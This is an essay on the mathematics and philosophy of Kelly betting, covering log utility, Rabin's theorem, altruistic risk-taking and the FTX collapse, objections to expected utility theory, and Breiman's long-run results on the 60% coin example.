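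The buyer doesn't have to be risk-neutral. A Kelly bettor with $10,000 would also buy the position for $103 and value the deal at about 98 cents. Demski notes that richer Kelly bettors can profit in this way by insuring poorer ones, so the profits from insurance do not show that linear utility is better. Bernoulli's merchant and insurer also had the same utility function.

A more careful version of the objection, which Demski credits to Stuart Armstrong, applies the axioms directly to money and concludes that agents should be risk-neutral about it. One commenter suggests that this holds only if the risk is almost independent of the rest of the market and can be shared among a great many traders who value small sums linearly. Demski agrees that the arguments are weak without such assumptions. Even where these conditions hold, the bettor's utility function wouldn't have to change. A Kelly bettor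 who could always sell a gamble for its expected value would take every favourable bet on offer and sell it immediately. They would act like an expected-money maximiser because the market had removed the risk.

Demski also answers the insurance objection by arguing that Kelly bettors end up with most of the money in the long run. He imagines an investment that triples the money put into it half the time and loses it all otherwise. An expected-money maximiser invests everything each round and has only a 1 in 32 chance of surviving five rounds, while a Kelly bettor invests 25% of their wealth each round. This answer depends on what happens over many bets, whereas the reply about money pumps works even for a single bet.

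### Rabin's theorem

Log utility may be a coherent attitude to risk without being the one people have. Many people turn down even small bets with slightly favourable odds. In *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, the economist Matthew Rabin (2000) proved that explaining these refusals by the diminishing value of money has absurd consequences. He called his result a calibration theorem because he used choices about small bets to work out what the same utility function implies about large ones.

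A reader quotes one of Rabin's examples in the discussion of *Weird Things About Money*. Suppose someone would refuse a 50-50 bet to lose $10 or gain $10.10 at any level of wealth, solely because of the shape of their utility function. Then they must also refuse a 50-50 bet to lose $1,000 or gain all the money in the world.

The proof needs only concavity and some arithmetic. Let D be the utility the person would lose if they lost $10. Since they refuse the bet, gaining $10.10 would add at most D. They would also refuse it if they were $10.10 richer, so the next $10.10 adds at most D/1.01, the one after that at most D/1.01², and so on. However many of these gains they receive, the total is never more than

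D + D/1.01 + D/1.01² + … = 101·D

In the other direction, each further $10.10 they lose lowers their utility by at least 1.01 times as much as the one before. A loss of about $1,000 is 99 of these steps, which together lower utility by at least 169·D. That is more than any gain could add, so the person refuses the large bet whatever the prize.

Would a Kelly bettor refuse the small bet? They accept it if the geometric mean of the two outcomes is higher than their current wealth w, which means that

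(w + 10.10)(w − 10) > w²

This simplifies to 0.10·w > 101, so they accept as soon as they have more than $1,010. In general, a Kelly bettor accepts a 50-50 bet to lose L or gain G if their wealth is above GL/(G − L). The same reader quotes two examples in which Rabin assumes only that the person refuses the small bet up to a certain level of wealth:

| Small 50-50 bet | Person refuses it | Large 50-50 bet they must then refuse | A Kelly bettor accepts the small bet above |
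|---|---|---|---|
| Lose $10, gain $10.10 | At any wealth | Lose $1,000, gain any sum | $1,010 |
| Lose $100, gain $105 | Below $350,000 | Lose $4,000, gain $635,670 (with $340,000) | $2,100 |
| Lose $100, gain $125 | Below $100,000 | Lose $600, gain $36 billion (with $90,000) | $500 |

The Kelly bettor would accept the large bets. With $340,000, they would accept an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining anything over about $4,048. With $90,000, they would accept an even chance of losing $600 or gaining anything over about $604.

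So Rabin's theorem shows that log utility can't explain why people with plenty of money turn down small favourable bets, not that log utility is absurd. Anyone who defends Kelly betting on the grounds that people already behave like log utility maximisers has to account for those refusals.

Economists disagree about what does explain the behaviour. Rabin took it as evidence against expected utility theory. According to Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, Cox and Sadiraj replied that the problem affects only theories in which utility depends on total wealth, not those in which it depends on income. Their reply doesn't support log utility of wealth as the explanation, because that utility depends on total wealth. Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, showed that similar arguments apply to general alternatives to expected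 utility theory, so giving up the theory doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

Some commenters on Demski's essay suggest a simpler explanation, that people refuse small bets because they aren't worth the trouble. Someone offered a bet with an average profit of five cents has to consider whether it is fair and whether the other side will pay, and might have to visit a cash machine if they lose. Demski points out that professional traders would write a program to accept such bets as fast as possible. If people refuse small bets because of the trouble, we can infer little about the shape of their utility function from their refusals.

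### Should someone who gives money away be risk-neutral?

The usual reason for thinking that money has diminishing value is that people spend it on themselves, and a second million dollars improves a person's life less than the first. Someone who plans to give the money away can help a different person with each extra dollar, so Demski suggests that marginal utility diminishes much more slowly for an altruist. If it hardly diminishes at all, an altruist should bet much more than the Kelly rule recommends.

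Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, said he took this view. He was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. In his interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours (2022), he was certain that the returns to good itself never diminish, because "more good is more good", but he was less sure about the returns to money. He guessed that donors could spend at least $100 billion before they risked running out of good things to do with it, since governments spend tens of trillions of dollars a year and mitigating a single tropical disease can cost a billion a year.

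The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, then described an equal chance of turning $10 billion into $20 billion or nothing. He said this would be madness for someone who wanted the money for themselves, but for an altruist it was "not so crazy" and perhaps an even bet. Bankman-Fried completely agreed. He also said that before starting FTX he had given it a 20% chance of success, which made him the most optimistic person at his company. He went ahead because the possible profits were so large.

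He went further in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022). The host, economist Tyler Cowen, asked whether a follower of Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Bankman-Fried said yes, adding that he felt very strongly about it. Cowen then proposed a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything, and asked whether he would keep playing it, double or nothing. Playing ten times would raise the expected number of Earths by about 22% but leave only a 0.12% chance that anything survived. Bankman-Fried first asked to assume that the two Earths would not interact. When Cowen said the game would lead to nonexistence, Bankman-Fried answered that it might lead to "an enormously valuable existence". Elm Wealth's *A Missing Piece of the SBF Puzzle* (2022) quotes him as saying "yeah"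 to repeated play, but this word isn't in the official transcript.

Cowen's question was about welfare, and being risk-neutral about welfare doesn't determine how someone should bet money. If each extra billion dollars does less good than the one before, someone who maximises expected welfare will be risk-averse about money. The argument for betting more than Kelly therefore depends on the empirical claim that the good done by a donor's money is nearly proportional to the amount.

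Bankman-Fried discussed the Kelly rule in a December 2020 Twitter thread, which Elm Wealth quotes. He imagined someone with $100,000 and a 10% chance of winning 10,000 times their stake. The Kelly rule recommends staking about $10,000. He said he would stake more like $50,000, because his utility function was "closer to linear". But someone with linear utility would stake the full $100,000. If he had a power utility function and counted only the $100,000 as his wealth, a $50,000 stake would imply a relative risk aversion of about 0.76, which is closer to log utility (1) than to linear utility (0).

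In the thread, he also made a better argument for his position, which is that maximising the expected logarithm of W plus a trillion dollars is almost the same as maximising expected W if W is much less than a trillion. The idea is that a donor's money is a small addition to everything the world spends. Viswanathan described the same effect for players with money in the bank. If a donor with $100,000 counts a trillion dollars of other people's money as part of the bankroll, the Kelly stake on the 60% coin is about $200 billion, so they should stake everything they have. On this view, the altruist can have log utility too, and the dispute is about whose money belongs inside the logarithm.

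### Diminishing returns to giving

How risk-averse the donor should be depends heavily on the size of that larger pool. Suppose a donor has $10 billion, others have T billion for the same purposes, and the good done depends on the logarithm of the total. The donor's relative risk aversion about their own money is then 10/(10 + T). If T is 1,000, an equal chance of doubling the $10 billion or losing it is worth about as much as a sure $9.95 billion, so it is very nearly an even bet, as Wiblin suggested. If T is only 10, the donor's relative risk aversion is one half, the same as with square-root utility. The same gamble is then worth about $7.3 billion, and the donor should refuse it.

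Which case is closer to the truth depends on how many good uses there are for the money. Donors who choose well fund the best projects first, so later money generally does less good. Bankman-Fried partly acknowledged this to Cowen, saying that donors could spend billions of dollars a year extremely effectively, but that effective altruism needed new ways to spend money before it could use everything it was going to have. Introducing the interview for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin described him as the largest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects. If so, his money was a large part of what those projects could expect, and comparing it with government budgets probably makes its returns seem to diminish more slowly than they did.

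None of this shows that altruists should use exactly log utility. A small donor to a large cause has good reason to be nearly risk-neutral, but that reason weakens as the donor's share of the cause's funding grows.

### The collapse of FTX

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, according to the episode notes for 80,000 Hours' *Sam Bankman-Fried on taking a high-risk approach to crypto and doing good* (2022). 80,000 Hours added a statement to the interview saying that it no longer endorsed its portrayal of Bankman-Fried as a positive example. Wiblin also published clarifications of his views on diminishing returns and risk aversion.

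Many people blamed the collapse on his attitude to risk. Elm Wealth, an investment firm, argued that having almost no risk aversion might explain his story better than anything else, since someone who keeps maximising expected money will almost surely go bust. In *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, Constantin criticised the company's leaders for believing that altruists should bet more than the Kelly rule recommends. She called this extreme risk-seeking, but a person with linear utility is risk-neutral and wouldn't pay more for a gamble than its expected value.

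The collapse isn't a clean test of that belief. In *Annotated*, a commentary on Bankman-Fried's own account of events, White points out that FTX had lent Alameda Research, his trading firm, billions of dollars of its customers' money in exchange for FTT tokens. She also cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission's claim that he directed FTX to divert billions more after lenders recalled their loans to Alameda. The Kelly rule and its linear alternative both concern how much of one's own money to stake, and neither permits taking customers' deposits. Elm Wealth similarly cautioned that the facts were not yet known and that nothing in its argument justified fraud.

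One bankruptcy also cannot refute the case for maximising expected money, because someone who follows that rule expects to fail most of the time and accepts this for the sake of rare, enormous successes. But the case assumes that the worst outcome is ending up with nothing. In Wiblin's example, the donor loses $10 billion and the world is no worse off than if they had never had it. When a company fails while owing its customers billions of dollars, the loss is greater than the owner's wealth, and an altruist has to count the customers' losses too.

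The calculation also depends on getting the probabilities right. In the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded nine months before the bankruptcy, Bankman-Fried put the chance that he would end up giving away less than $1 billion at under 10%. He may have been unlucky. But an expected-money maximiser who can choose the stake puts everything on any bet that seems even slightly favourable, so slightly overestimating the chance of winning can lead them to stake everything on a bet they should have refused.

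## Where log utility strains expected utility theory

A Kelly bettor never stakes everything on a bet they might lose, however confident they are, so overconfidence can't cost them all their money in one bet. They avoid such stakes because the logarithm of wealth falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, which gives having nothing a utility of minus infinity. This is awkward for expected utility theory, which gives every outcome a finite utility.

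### Ruin and the continuity axiom

Suppose the bettor with $100 can either keep it or take a single flip of the 60% coin with both payoffs fixed in advance. The less tails leaves them with, the more heads has to pay:

| Wealth after tails | Wealth after heads must exceed |
|---|---|
| $50 | $159 |
| $1 | $2,154 |
| 1 cent | $46,416 |
| $0 | No sum is enough |

An expected-money maximiser would risk the whole $100 for anything over $166.67.

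A Kelly bettor refuses any risk of ruin, however small. Suppose a ticket leaves the bettor with a billion dollars, except for a one-in-a-trillion chance that it leaves them with nothing. Its expected log wealth is minus infinity, so the bettor would rather be left with one cent for certain.

This breaks the continuity axiom. Since the bettor prefers $200 to $100 and $100 to nothing, the axiom requires some chance of $200, with nothing otherwise, that they value as much as a sure $100. For an expected-money maximiser that chance is 50%, and for someone with square-root utility it is about 71%. For a Kelly bettor there is no such chance, because any chance below 100% makes the gamble worse than a sure $100, and a 100% chance makes it better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) notes that the axiom fails in the same way whenever an outcome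 has infinite value or disvalue.

The LessWrong post *Should We Maximize the Geometric Expectation of Utility* points out that an agent who breaks continuity can end up worse off with a probability as close to 1 as you like. For example, a Kelly bettor who held the billion-dollar ticket would sell it for a cent. One commenter replies that this isn't a proper money pump, because the loss is never certain.

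The ties are probably a bigger problem. Every gamble with any chance of ruin has the same expected utility, so the bettor is indifferent between a 1% chance of ruin and a 99% chance. Few people can rule out losing everything, and a bettor who took this literally would have no reason to prefer one real option to another.

### Repairing the lower end

The easiest repair is to apply the theory only to gambles that leave the bettor with some money. All four axioms then hold. This changes nothing for a bettor who sets their own stakes on ordinary bets, since they would never choose to risk ruin. But the theory can't guide a business owner whose every option carries some risk of bankruptcy. The owner could compare options first by their chance of ruin, and use expected log wealth only to break ties. This lexicographic rule is more useful, but it still violates continuity, and the owner would still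 give up a billion dollars to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of ruin.

Another repair is to count the bettor's money outside the game. If they have $10 elsewhere, their utility is ln(w + 10), which is finite when the bankroll w is zero. They stake $22 on the 60% coin instead of $20, and they would accept up to a 21% chance of losing the whole $100 for the chance to double it. Counting outside money is often realistic, because most people who lose a bankroll still have wages. But if a gamble could take the other $10 as well, the utility of losing everything is again minus infinity.

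A more thorough repair is to use a bounded utility function, which has a floor and a ceiling. For example, u(w) = w/(w + 100) is 0 at zero wealth and approaches 1 as wealth grows. At $100, its relative risk aversion is exactly 1, as with log utility, and the agent stakes $20.20 on the 60% coin. They would also accept up to a 25% chance of ruin to double their money. But with $10,000 they stake only 10.2% of their wealth, and with $10 they stake everything. An agent with bounded utility can follow the Kelly rule closely over some range of wealth but not everywhere, because only the logarithm has a relative risk aversion of 1 at every level of wealth, and it has neither a floor nor a ceiling.

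### Games with infinite expected log wealth

Log utility also causes trouble because it has no upper bound. The original St Petersburg game has a finite expected log utility, but faster-growing prizes can make it infinite. In an example the mathematician Karl Menger published in 1934, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on throw n, the prize raises the player's wealth from W to W·e^(2ⁿ). A player who starts with $100 ends up with about $739 if heads comes on the first throw, $5,460 on the second, $298,000 on the third and $889 million on the fourth.

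The prize on throw n adds 2ⁿ to the logarithm of wealth, and its probability is 1/2ⁿ. Each possible throw therefore adds 1 to the expected gain in log wealth, so the total is infinite. Menger concluded that only bounded utility functions can avoid such paradoxes. The economist Paul Samuelson called Menger's paper "a modern classic that stands above all criticism".

Peters (2011) disagreed in *Menger 1934 revisited*. He pointed out that even the worst result pays more than six times the player's wealth, so a player with $100 can't lose money on a ticket that costs less than about $639. He also argued that Menger had overlooked a second infinity. Bernoulli's formula subtracts the utility the player gives up by buying the ticket, and this becomes infinite if the ticket costs everything they have. The formula then subtracts an infinite loss from an infinite gain, so the result is undefined and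 doesn't recommend buying. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) similarly argues that log utility "imposes a no-bankruptcy condition", so the player won't pay an arbitrarily high price.

This is a fair criticism of Menger's example, but it doesn't resolve the problem with log utility. Suppose the ticket pays Menger's prizes only if the first heads comes on throw 20 or later. The chance of winning anything is 1 in 524,288. The expected gain in log wealth is still infinite, so a Kelly bettor with $100 would pay $99.99 for the ticket and almost certainly be left with one cent.

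The infinity isn't even essential. If the game stops after 29 throws, the ten possible prizes add about 10 to expected log wealth, while falling from $100 to one cent subtracts about 9.2. The bettor still pays $99.99. (The smallest of these prizes is a number of dollars with more than 455,000 digits, so nobody could pay it. As with the original game, that isn't a complete answer, because in the infinite version even a tiny chance that the promise is good leaves the expected utility infinite.)

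In *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing*, Ziemba and MacLean mention two ways to deal with infinite expected utility: bounding utility, or comparing the relative growth of wealth under different choices, an approach due to Thomas Cover and Joy Thomas. The philosopher Mark Colyvan proposed a similar rule for expected utility in general, which takes the difference in utility between two options in each possible state of the world and averages the differences. If someone adds a dollar to every prize in Menger's game, its expected utility is still infinite, but Colyvan's rule ranks the improved game higher because it is better on every throw. The rule doesn't limit the price of a ticket, though, because the average difference between paying $99.99 and staying out is still infinite.

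### How repeated bets can ruin a Kelly bettor

An expected-money maximiser stakes everything on the 60% coin each time and is almost certain to end up with nothing. People often cite this to defend log utility, but a different series of bets also leaves a Kelly bettor almost certain to end up with nothing.

Suppose the bettor can choose any number k before each flip of the 60% coin. Heads multiplies their wealth by k and tails divides it by k. The expected change in log wealth is

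0.6·ln k − 0.4·ln k = 0.2·ln k

which is higher the larger k is. If wealth can't fall below one cent, a Kelly bettor with $100 chooses k = 10,000. Heads gives them $1 million and tails leaves them with one cent. If they win, they choose k = 100 million, which gives them either $100 trillion or one cent.

Counting wealth in cents makes the parallel with the expected-money maximiser exact. Heads doubles the logarithm of the Kelly bettor's wealth and tails reduces it to zero, just as heads doubles the expected-money maximiser's wealth and tails reduces it to zero. Both start with $100:

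| Rounds | Chance of no loss so far | Expected-money maximiser's wealth if so | Kelly bettor's wealth if so | Expected utility compared with the start, for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | $200 | $1 million | 1.2 times |
| 2 | 36% | $400 | $100 trillion | 1.44 times |
| 3 | 21.6% | $800 | $10³⁰ | 1.73 times |
| 10 | 0.6% | $102,400 | $10⁴⁰⁹⁴ | 6.19 times |

A Kelly bettor will play even though they can see that they will almost certainly end up with a cent, because for any fixed number of rounds, choosing the largest possible k every time gives the highest expected log wealth at the end.

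The bets are very strange. At ordinary odds, where the profit is a fixed multiple of the stake, the Kelly stake on this coin is always less than 60% of the bankroll. Whoever offers the strange bets also needs far more money than exists. The ruin also depends on there being a smallest coin, because if money were infinitely divisible, there would be no largest k and so no best choice. But the expected-money maximiser's ruin depends on a similar limit, since with unlimited credit they would have no largest stake either.

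So ruin isn't a good reason to prefer log utility to linear utility. If knowingly accepting almost certain ruin shows a fault in an agent's utility function, log utility has that fault too. If it doesn't, because both agents get the gambles they prefer, the expected-money maximiser has done nothing wrong. Similar bets can lead an agent to almost certain ruin under any utility function without a ceiling, but not the bounded agent with u(w) = w/(w + 100). That agent would risk their $100 on the 60% coin if winning would leave them with more than $500, but after winning they would refuse to risk everything again for any prize.

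Some people follow the Kelly rule because it makes them very likely to finish ahead of other bettors. They should refuse the strange bets, because someone who stays out is very likely to finish ahead of someone who keeps accepting them. Their goal therefore differs from maximising expected log utility, although both lead to the same stakes on ordinary bets.

### The logarithm of money and the logarithm of utility

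A bettor can describe the Kelly rule without mentioning logarithms. The geometric expectation of a gamble is the product of its outcomes, each raised to the power of its probability:

G = x₁^p₁ · x₂^p₂ · … · xₙ^pₙ

The logarithm of G is the expected logarithm of the outcomes, so maximising one maximises the other. If the outcomes are sums of money, maximising G is the Kelly rule. In *Geometric Rationality*, Garrabrant (2022) uses the title phrase for techniques that tend to maximise the geometric expectation of what he calls "natural features" of the world. They include Kelly betting and Nash bargaining, in which people choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains.

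Maximising the geometric expectation of utility is a different proposal. Under it, a bettor who already has log utility would maximise the expected logarithm of the logarithm of wealth. On the 60% coin, they would stake 16.5% of their $100 if $1 has a utility of zero, or 18.1% if one cent does. The choice of zero point changes the bet, which it wouldn't for an ordinary expected utility maximiser, and the method doesn't work if some utilities are negative.

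*Should We Maximize the Geometric Expectation of Utility* treats assigning utilities and choosing how to average them as two separate decisions. A commenter disagrees, using the example of a robot that acts on his behalf. He would want to know how the robot was going to average the utilities before he assigned them, since he would need different numbers for each method. He is right if utilities only describe choices. The distinction makes sense only if we can know how good an outcome is without looking at choices between gambles.

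Maximising the geometric expectation of a utility function V doesn't break any axioms of expected utility theory when all the utilities are positive. StrivingForLegibility (2024), in *Expected Utility, Geometric Utility, and Other Equivalent Representations*, proves that an agent who does this is an ordinary expected utility maximiser whose utility function is ln V.

A utility of zero changes this. Suppose option A has a utility of 4, option B has a utility of 1, and a third outcome Z has a utility of zero. The agent prefers A to B. Now let a fair coin decide between each option and Z:

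- A or Z: 4^½ × 0^½ = 0
- B or Z: 1^½ × 0^½ = 0

The agent is indifferent between these two gambles even though B is worse than A. This violates the Stanford Encyclopedia's version of independence, under which a gamble containing B is at least as good as the same gamble containing A if and only if B is at least as good as A. The proof works for any two unequal positive utilities and any chance of Z. The agent still satisfies a weaker form of independence, which only forbids the preference from reversing. The Kelly bettor violates independence in the same way if A is $200, B is $100 and Z is ruin.

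### Giving up independence for fairness

Garrabrant's own reason for rejecting independence is fairness, and his method produces an actual reversal. It first works out each person's ordinary expected utility and then combines the results geometrically. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* retells his story of a married couple choosing where to live. The husband prefers Boston and the wife prefers Atlanta, but the husband might get a job in San Francisco, which he would like even more. Suppose San Francisco has a utility of 10 for him and 1 for her, and the chance of the job is 80%:

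| Plan | Husband | Wife | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Atlanta | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| San Francisco if possible, otherwise Boston | 8.8 | 1 | 8.8 |
| San Francisco if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 8.2 | 1.4 | 11.48 |

The couple choose Boston if the job isn't a possibility. If there is an 80% chance of the job, their second choice is Atlanta, because the husband will probably get what he wants and it seems fair for the wife to get her way if he doesn't. Garrabrant's supporters extend this reasoning to a single person with conflicting desires, or to the different people that someone might turn out to be. StrivingForLegibility explains that Garrabrant presents Kelly betting as a negotiation between possible versions of the bettor, whose influence is proportional to their probability.

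The usual objection is that someone can exploit the couple. Suppose the job falls through. If the couple then decide afresh, they prefer Boston and will pay a penny to switch to it. They could have had Boston without paying by making it their second choice at the start. The couple's defenders answer that they should refuse to switch, because they chose Atlanta as part of a fair plan. This works, but it makes the couple's choice depend on something that could have happened and didn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites a proof by Peter Hammond that people who don't maximise expected utility must either be inconsistent over time or give up judging choices only by their consequences. The couple do the second. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* describes their attitude as wisdom, but raises the concern that discovering a new option can reverse the couple's preference between two old ones.

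Another reply keeps independence by describing the outcomes more fully. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* discusses Mark Machina's example of a mother with one treat and two children, who would rather toss a coin than give the treat directly to either child. If the only outcomes are which child gets the treat, no expected utility maximiser can prefer the coin toss to both alternatives. If the outcomes also include whether the choice was fair, her preference is consistent with expected utility theory. The couple could similarly distinguish between living in Atlanta after losing the chance of San Francisco and living there without ever having had that chance. This is a reasonable account of what they care about, but independence rules out much less if we can redescribe outcomes whenever a choice seems to violate it.

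### Buchak's risk-weighted utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak also rejects independence, but because of risk rather than fairness. In *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (2017), she argues that a rational decision depends on an agent's attitude to risk as well as on utilities and probabilities. In her theory, someone can be cautious even if every extra dollar is worth the same to them.

The theory starts from another way of writing expected utility, which *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) sets out. Rank the possible utilities from worst to best, u₁ to uₙ. The agent gets at least u₁, and may then get each improvement on it. Multiply each improvement by the chance of doing at least that well, and add the results to u₁. Buchak's change is to apply a function r to each of those chances:

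REU = u₁ + r(P₂)·(u₂ − u₁) + … + r(Pₙ)·(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

Here Pⱼ is the chance of getting at least uⱼ. If r(P) = P, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(P) is lower than P, the agent gives less weight to improvements they may not get.

This allows the choices that many people make in Allais's example with a hundred tickets. Let r(P) = P^1.2 and let utility be linear in money. In the first choice, the gamble with the $2,500 prize is worth $2,398, so the agent takes the sure $2,400. In the second, where 66 of the tickets pay nothing under either option, the chance of $2,500 is worth $661 and the chance of $2,400 is worth $658, so the agent takes the chance of $2,500. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Risk and Rationality* lists three responses to such choices: call them irrational, redescribe the outcomes or reject expected utility theory. Buchak defends the third. Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality*,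 adds that Rabin's theorem strongly suggests that concave utility can't fully explain plausible levels of risk aversion.

Buchak's agent is still quite different from Garrabrant's couple. Her agent would never rank a coin toss above both of its possible outcomes, because the risk-weighted value of a gamble is never higher than the utility of its best outcome.

Her agent also differs from a Kelly bettor. With linear utility and r(P) = P^1.2, a 60% chance gets a weight of about 54%, which is more than half, so the agent stakes the whole $100 on the 60% coin. With a more cautious r that put the weight below half, the agent would stake nothing. Risk weighting alone doesn't lead to a stake in between, such as Kelly's $20. If the agent also has log utility, they bet like a Kelly bettor who thinks the chance of heads is about 54%, and stake $8.35.

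## What the Kelly rule guarantees over many bets

Expected utility theory and its rivals disagree about how an agent should value a single gamble. The best-known theorems about the Kelly rule avoid that dispute, because they compare amounts of money rather than utilities. They describe how someone who follows the rule will fare, over a series of bets, against people who bet differently. (Whether this is a good reason to follow the rule is a separate question.)

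### The expected ratio of a rival's wealth to the Kelly bettor's

Suppose a Kelly bettor and a rival each start with $100 and bet on the same flips of the 60% coin. The Kelly bettor stakes 20% of their wealth and the rival stakes some other fraction f. Heads multiplies the ratio of the rival's wealth to the Kelly bettor's by (1 + f)/1.2, and tails multiplies it by (1 − f)/0.8. The expected ratio after one flip is therefore

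0.6·(1 + f)/1.2 + 0.4·(1 − f)/0.8 = 0.5·(1 + f) + 0.5·(1 − f) = 1

The rival's stake cancels out on this flip and every later one, even if the rival changes it in response to earlier results. The expected ratio is therefore 1 after any number of flips.

Finkelstein and Whitley (1981), in *Optimal strategies for repeated games*, proved that the expected ratio of a rival's wealth to the Kelly bettor's is at most 1 after any number of bets. They assumed that each round offers the same choice of bets, that the rounds are independent, that every bet has a finite expected profit and that nobody can lose more than they stake. The expected ratio is below 1 if the rival puts money on bets that a Kelly bettor would decline, such as an even chance of losing a dollar or winning 90 cents.

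To see why, suppose the Kelly bettor moves a tiny share ε of their wealth into the rival's bets. This changes their expected log wealth by about ε times (the expected ratio minus 1). If the expected ratio were above 1, the move would raise expected log wealth, which is impossible because the Kelly bettor has already maximised it. Bell and Cover (1988) also proved the converse in *Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios*. As long as bettors can mix any two sets of bets, only bets that maximise expected log wealth keep every rival's expected ratio at or below 1.

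It follows that a rival's chance of having at least c times the Kelly bettor's wealth is at most 1/c. For example, the chance is at most 50% for at least twice as much and 10% for at least ten times as much. After 100 flips, someone who stakes everything each time has either nothing or about 1.5 × 10²² times as much as the Kelly bettor. The chance of having that much is 6.5 in 10²³, so the expected ratio is still 1.

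An expected ratio of 1 doesn't mean the two bettors do equally well because, as Finkelstein and Whitley point out, the inverse ratio can have a higher expected value. If the rival stakes 10% on each of 100 flips, the expected ratio of the rival's wealth to the Kelly bettor's is 1, but the expected ratio of the Kelly bettor's wealth to the rival's is about 2.7. They proved that this second figure is never below 1, and equals 1 only if the rival's bets always have the same results as the Kelly bettor's.

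### Outgrowing other strategies

Suppose a rival always stakes the same fraction of their wealth, and that fraction isn't 20%. On each flip, the logarithm of the ratio of the Kelly bettor's wealth to the rival's rises on average by the difference between their growth rates. The law of large numbers is enough to show that this ratio grows without limit as the number of flips increases.

Breiman's *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961) extended this to rivals who vary their bets as they like. His theorem assumes independent repetitions of a game with finitely many outcomes. On each bet, the rival's shortfall is the Kelly bettor's growth rate minus the expected change in the rival's log wealth. If the rival never risks going broke, then with probability 1 the ratio of the Kelly bettor's wealth to the rival's tends to infinity if the shortfalls add up to infinity, and to a finite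 limit otherwise.

The proof uses the ratio of the rival's wealth to the Kelly bettor's, which is never negative and on average never rises from one bet to the next. This makes it a supermartingale, and a standard theorem guarantees that it converges. The logarithm of the Kelly bettor's lead is the sum of the rival's shortfalls plus random fluctuations that average zero. Breiman showed that these fluctuations can't cancel out the shortfalls if their sum is infinite.

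This result is stronger than Kelly's, which only compares growth rates. Finkelstein and Whitley give an example in which one strategy leaves a bettor with $1 after n bets and another leaves e^√n dollars. Both have a long-run growth rate of zero, although the second leaves the bettor with about $22,000 after 100 bets.

People often state Breiman's theorem as "the Kelly rule eventually beats any 'essentially different' strategy". Thorp (1971), in *Portfolio Choice and the Kelly Criterion*, warned that this phrase hides subtleties that many writers miss. A rival who stakes 90% on the first flip and the Kelly stake of 20% afterwards has $190 to the Kelly bettor's $120 if the first flip lands heads, and stays 58% richer forever. Ziemba and MacLean take "essentially different" to mean differing infinitely often, but that isn't enough either. A rival could exceed the 20% stake by 10% divided by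 the number of the flip, staking 30% on the first flip, 25% on the second, 23.3% on the third and so on. Their stake is never exactly the Kelly stake, but the total expected growth they lose over all the flips is less than half of what the Kelly bettor expects from a single flip.

The theorem doesn't specify how long the Kelly bettor has to wait to get ahead. Thorp called for more work on this, since nobody makes infinitely many bets. On the 60% coin, the Kelly bettor needs roughly 1,000 flips to have a 95% chance of being ahead of someone who stakes 10%, and about 100,000 to have the same chance against someone who stakes 21%.

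### The median and the mean after 100 flips

Here is how some fixed stakes compare with the Kelly stake over 100 flips, starting from $100:

| Stake | Median wealth | Mean wealth | Chance that the Kelly bettor is richer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $450 | $724 | 70% |
| 20% (Kelly) | $749 | $5,050 | – |
| 21% | $745 | $6,120 | 54% |
| 40% | $78 | $219,976 | 87% |
| 100% | $0 | $8.3 billion | Almost 100% |

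For someone who always stakes the same fraction on heads, more heads means more money, so their median wealth is what they have after the median number of heads. In 100 flips the median is 60 heads. The stake that maximises (1 + f)⁶⁰ × (1 − f)⁴⁰ is exactly 20%, so the Kelly stake gives the highest median wealth of any fixed stake. For other numbers of flips, the median may not be exactly 60% of the total, but it is always within one head of it. The fixed stake that gives the highest median wealth therefore approaches 20% as the number of flips increases.

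The mean keeps rising with the stake, because each flip multiplies expected wealth by 1 + 0.2f. Staking everything therefore has the highest mean in the table, although it has the lowest median. Even for the Kelly bettor, more than half of the $5,050 mean comes from runs with at least 69 heads, which happen only 4% of the time. The Kelly bettor's chance of finishing above $5,050 is about 18%.

Someone who stakes everything on every toss and gets 100 heads in a row ends up with about $1.3 × 10³². Multiplying this by the probability of 100 heads, 6.5 in 10²³, gives the mean of $8.3 billion. The mean can depend almost entirely on the amount won in the luckiest runs, which has no effect on the median.

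### Reaching a target

Breiman's paper also includes a theorem comparing the expected number of bets that the Kelly rule and any other strategy need to reach a large sum of money. As the target increases, the rival's expected number minus the Kelly bettor's approaches the sum of the rival's expected shortfalls divided by the Kelly growth rate. This limit is never negative, and it is zero only if the rival's bets are equivalent to the Kelly bettor's.

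For example, someone who stakes 10% on the first ten flips and 20% afterwards takes, on average, about two and a half flips longer than the Kelly bettor to reach a very distant target. For someone who always stakes 10%, the delay grows without limit as the target rises. They need about 615 flips on average to turn $100 into $1 million, while the Kelly bettor needs about 460.

This is because the logarithm of wealth has to rise by a certain amount to reach the target, and dividing that amount by the growth rate gives the approximate number of bets. The number is only approximate because a bettor usually overshoots the target a little. Breiman showed that the average overshoot approaches the same value for every strategy that stays close enough to the Kelly rule, so it cancels out when these strategies are compared. His proof requires that the possible changes in log wealth are not all whole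 multiples of a single number. The 60% coin satisfies this condition.

The Kelly rule isn't always the fastest way to reach a nearby target. Breiman couldn't find the fastest strategy for such targets, but conjectured that the bettor should follow the Kelly rule until they get close enough, then stake just enough to hit the target exactly.

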